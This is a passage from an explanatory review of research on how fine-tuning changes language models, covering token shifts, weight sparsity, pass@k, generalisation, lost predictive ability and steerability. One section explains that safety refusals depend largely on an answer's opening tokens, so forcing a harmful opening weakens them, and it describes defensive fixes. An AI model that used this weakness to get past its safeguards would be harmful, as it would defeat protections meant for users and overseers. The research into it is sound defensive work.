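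The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In one example, the base model's first choices already included the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the information about the dog's size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Their fine-tuned versions had gone through only SFT, so the pattern isn't specific to RLHF.

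If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a good prompt might have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues gave base models some general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chatbot. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on a varied set of 1,000 instructions.

These results are good evidence that the base models already had the knowledge they needed for such questions. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little, because the base model always continued the chat model's text instead of its own. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, the base model would reproduce a 20-token answer less than 1% of the time. In the bread example, a model tuned to flatter differs from the base model only in opening with "Great", because the base model would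 continue the same way after that word. This counts as a change to one word in 13, but the user gets a completely different answer.

Ranking tokens also hides changes in probability. A token that rises from 40% to 99% counts as unchanged if it was already the first choice, although the model used to write something else more than half the time. The count also weights "Thank" the same as a digit in a calculation.

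### Safety training and the opening of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for safety training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each token of those answers. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

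The opening of an answer matters because refusals nearly always start the same way. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its answers with a refusal.

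They explain why training stops there. In SFT, models imitate human-written answers, and people don't naturally write answers that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers. Once it almost always refuses at the start, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one. So its refusals are a shallow pattern relative to any change that gets it past the opening.

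To fix this, they added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This made the model differ more from the base model later in the answer, and often made its safety more robust. They also designed a training objective that limits how much the first few tokens of an answer can change, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo the model's refusals.

A model's activations can also show that an answer is harmful while the model continues to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers, and examined the activations at those tokens. The activations distinguished harmful text from harmless text more clearly the longer the answer went on, even where safety training had hardly changed what the model writes.

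### Does the training signal vanish?

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that better optimisation can't solve this problem, because standard training gives a model no reason to change its later tokens. The argument starts from a harm score between 0 and 1 for each complete answer. Let hₜ be the expected harm after the first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum over positions:

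gradient = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ ln P(yₜ | earlier tokens) ) ]

The covariance measures whether choosing one token instead of another changes the expected harm. If the first five tokens make the harm certain, later tokens can't change it, so the covariance at every later position is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position where the choice of token affects the expected harm.

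This proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the harm being certain. Suppose an answer opens with "Sorry", which makes it harmless, or "Sure". After "Sure", the model either turns back, which also makes the answer harmless, or carries on, which makes it harmful. If s is the probability of "Sure" and q is the probability of turning back after it, the expected harm is s × (1 − q). We can measure the training signal for each choice by how much the expected harm changes when the log-odds of that choice change slightly:

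| | Signal for the opening: s(1 − s)(1 − q) | Signal for turning back: sq(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, q = 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| s = 0.001, q = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

The training signal for turning back after a harmful opening is weaker than the signal for the opening itself, and it almost disappears once the model rarely says "Sure". But it would be exactly zero only if turning back couldn't make the answer less harmful, and then there would be little point in teaching the model to do it. Qi and colleagues' explanation, that the model rarely sees its own harmful openings, therefore covers more cases than the theorem does.

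The theorem also applies only to training that lowers the expected harm of the model's own answers. SFT penalises a model at every token of an example, including late ones, which is why examples of recovery can work. Young extends the conclusion to DPO, but the DPO loss includes the log-probability of the whole rejected answer, so it acts on all of that answer's tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), standard DPO suppressed unsafe tokens well into an answer, with an average score of 3.3 for tokens 20 to 100. Training the model in stages raised the score to 9.0. Unsafe text therefore became less likely, but the scores don't show that the model would refuse at that point.

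Another assumption is that training can adjust each position separately. Real models use the same weights at every position, and Young accepts in an appendix that training on early tokens can therefore change later ones. Young proves that such changes are uncorrelated with harm, but this follows directly from the assumption that the harm is already certain. Young suggests a useful test that measures both the divergence from the base model and the probability of a refusal at many points in harmful answers. If the theory is right, the divergence can be above zero at late positions, but refusals there should be no more likely than in the base model.

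Young's remedy rewards the model for starting to recover at any position. In the simplest version, this adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery. A constant of 3 would raise a base model's recovery rate from 1% to 17%. Reaching 90% would take a constant of about 6.8 and move the model further from the base model, so it could lose some fluency or knowledge.

### Old abilities behind new behaviour

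*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning does to the parts of a network that produced the old behaviour, which comparisons of text can't show. The researchers used small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. Fine-tuning often seemed to remove an ability, but they usually found it still there. Training had added a small change, which they call a wrapper, that altered how the network used the ability. When they later trained the network on a task that needed the ability, it came back after only a few steps.

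Lee, Bai and colleagues found something similar in a language model in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They identified parts of GPT-2's MLP layers that promote toxic words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. DPO hardly changed those parts, but it shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the parts less often. Yang and colleagues argued in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024) that triggering these parts less often accounts for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity, and that most of it comes from small shifts across many other neurons.

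In both accounts, DPO left the old material in place. But if Yang and colleagues are right, "a thin layer" is misleading, because the change is small at any one point and spread throughout the network. All these models were small, and the training was light compared with current post-training, so the results don't show that long training always leaves old abilities intact.

### How many weights change

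*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

The changed weights were spread evenly over nearly all the layers. A layer's weights form tables of numbers, and the rank of a change to a table is the number of independent directions it affects. On average, the rank was over 99% of the maximum, so the changes didn't reduce to a few directions. A change can have high rank even when it alters few numbers. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, changing only the diagonal alters 0.1% of the numbers but affects all 1,000 directions.

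Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, to find out whether the others mattered. With DPO, the new model had 94.0% of its weights in common with the original tuned model and scored slightly higher on average (41.9 versus 40.3). They needed a full training run to learn which weights to update, so this doesn't yet save compute.

The researchers expected the KL penalty to explain why so few weights changed, but removing it made almost no difference. The training data mattered much more. SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. So the number of weights that change depends less on whether the method is reinforcement learning or SFT than on whether the model might have written the training text itself.

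Rounding also explains part of this. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.5 can't become 0.501 in this format, because the next available number is about 0.504. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning computes changes to nearly all the weights, but that most of these changes are so small that rounding removes them. Larger steps made its training runs unstable, so developers who use reinforcement learning tend to choose steps small enough that rounding hides most changes. The small changes can still add up in the full-precision copy of the weights that the training program keeps.

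*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted the changes again with a method that allows for this rounding. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Reinforcement learning does therefore change fewer weights than SFT, but the claim that it changes only a small part of the network is too strong for some models. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most of the changes were in the middle layers and that more weights changed as training went on. The effect is still reliable enough to be useful. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that sends only the changed weights from the computers that train a model to those that generate its answers, without losing any information.

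None of these counts measures how much a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are a sum of 10,000 terms, each a weight multiplied by an activation of 1. Raising each weight by 0.001 raises the log-odds by 10, which can take the probability of a refusal from 0.7% to 99.3%. In a model with 7 billion weights, this changes only one weight in 700,000. Conversely, swapping the positions of two neurons, along with all their connections, changes many weights but doesn't affect the answers.

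### New abilities or more reliable ones

A base model may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and its tuned version nine times in ten. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a new ability. They often use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

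Researchers average this over all the questions in a test. (In practice, they sample more than k answers and calculate how often a random group of k would include a correct one.) Suppose a test has two questions. The base model gets the easier one right 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rates are 90% and 0%.

| Attempts per question (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
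|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The tuned model is much better than the base model with one attempt and worse with ten or more. Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with many. The researchers concluded that this training made models more reliable at problems they could already solve and slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve at all. But training on a stronger model's answers could extend that range.

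One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions, so luck doesn't explain all of the base model's successes. But Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, the tuned model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many attempts.

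Another objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a much longer run on a wider range of tasks. It reports that the tuned model solved some problems that the starting model never did, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimum for reinforcement learning multiplies the base model's odds of success on every question by e^(1/β). No question should therefore become harder, so where a tuned model in these experiments solves fewer problems than its base model, training must have fallen short of the optimum. Likely reasons are drift during training and the use of the same weights for every question.

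The formula also shows why the argument is partly about what counts as gaining an ability. A base model gives almost every answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve nearly every problem. But for someone who can make only ten attempts, a model that went from finding a solution once in a million attempts to finding one half the time has, for practical purposes, gained an ability.

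### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning or SFT holds up better when conditions change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods on a card game where players combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance under the new rule, but SFT made it worse. A navigation task gave similar results. The researchers still needed some SFT first, because without it the model didn't follow instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

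Later work has weakened the title's claim. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of SFT's failure to examples that always used the same instructions. A model could fit these examples without using the rule about face cards, so it learned to ignore the rule, a shallow pattern that failed when the rule changed. When the researchers varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tasks. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that performance under changed rules rose early in SFT and then fell, and that reinforcement learning mainly recovered what the later SFT had lost. A comparison can therefore favour either method, depending on when the SFT stops.

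Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities because it changes fewer weights. But they also found that SFT on a model's own answers changed few weights, so the advantage may come from training on familiar text rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Someone could test this by comparing the two methods on the same model-written answers and then changing the rules.

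### Predicting text

Fine-tuning can also take abilities away, including predicting text, which base models are trained to do. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how well base and tuned models predict text written by people. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

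Li and colleagues found that the tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo had higher perplexity than their base models on every kind of text tested, including Wikipedia, news stories and conversations with chatbots. The result for conversations is surprising because they resemble the tuned models' training data. The researchers then trained both versions further on each kind of text, and the tuned models still did worse.

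A tuned model might know which words are likely and simply be too confident about them. To check this, the researchers used a test that ignores probabilities and counts only how many guesses a model needs to find the last word of a story passage:

| Model | Right on first guess | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
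| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The tuned models also ranked the words less well, so overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, though the larger model's first guesses hardly suffered.

This seems to conflict with the finding that base and chat models mostly choose the same tokens, but the studies used different text. Lin and colleagues compared the models on answers written by the chat model, while Li and colleagues compared them mainly on text written by people. On their own writing, the tuned models gave their first choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models gave theirs less than 0.7. On human writing, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. A base model's activations also predicted the next few tokens of a tuned model's text better than the reverse. These results would make sense if a tuned model writes a narrow selection of what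 the base model could write, and has become worse at everything outside that selection.

Li and colleagues think the loss of predictive ability may be unavoidable. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to know roughly what it will write later, and it can do this by keeping to familiar phrases. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 of them on average. But to predict other people's text, a model has to stay uncertain about what comes next.

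The experiments don't establish that the two goals must conflict. They compare only base and finished models, so the loss could have come from any stage of fine-tuning, and one of the models labelled RLHF, Tülu 2, was trained on preferences with DPO. Developers can also try to limit the loss, as InstructGPT's did by mixing next-token training into RLHF.

### Adopting another point of view

Steerability is how well a model adopts a perspective or style when prompted to. Many tuned models give a narrow range of answers to a neutral prompt, but this doesn't show they can't give others, because a model can favour one view by default and still be fully steerable.

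In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one view weakens its ability to express the opposite one. They used questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

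Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't mention a perspective. As training continued, they also got worse at answering from the other side when instructed to, and this carried over to questions about work and family. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

A model that ignores such an instruction might be unable to tell which answer fits, or it might be able to tell but still give the other answer. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described a perspective and asked the model only which of the two answers expressed it. Performance on this recognition test often fell at almost the same rate as steerability. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the right answer.

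The researchers then took the final Llama 3.1 models, which scored near zero on both recognition and steerability, and trained them on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions. The models still mostly favoured the trained side by default, so a developer could restore much of a model's steerability without giving up the default behaviour.

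Such a quick recovery suggests that training had hidden the models' understanding of the other side without erasing it, much as the wrappers did in small networks. The recognition questions may also overstate what the models lost. They offered the same kind of choice as the training questions, so a model that had learned to pick the individualist answer every time would fail them even if it understood both sides. Consistent with this, some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

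Dierking and colleagues add that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one could have helped with the other directly. Their experiment therefore doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. It also used training data that favoured one side far more consistently than a real developer's would. However, they cite some evidence from released models: Sorensen and colleagues found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models on a wide range of tasks.

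They also propose a way to keep several views in a model's default answers. The developer chooses a target share for each perspective, and training adds a penalty for moving away from it. At the optimum, each perspective's share is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would produce one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split, setting α to 0.5 gives shares of about 91% and 9%. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view stay as they were under RLHF, so the model can still learn to express each view well.

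In a preliminary test on a version of Llama 3 8B, this method moved the model's answers closer to the target on one cultural difference, but training made them more one-sided on another. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.
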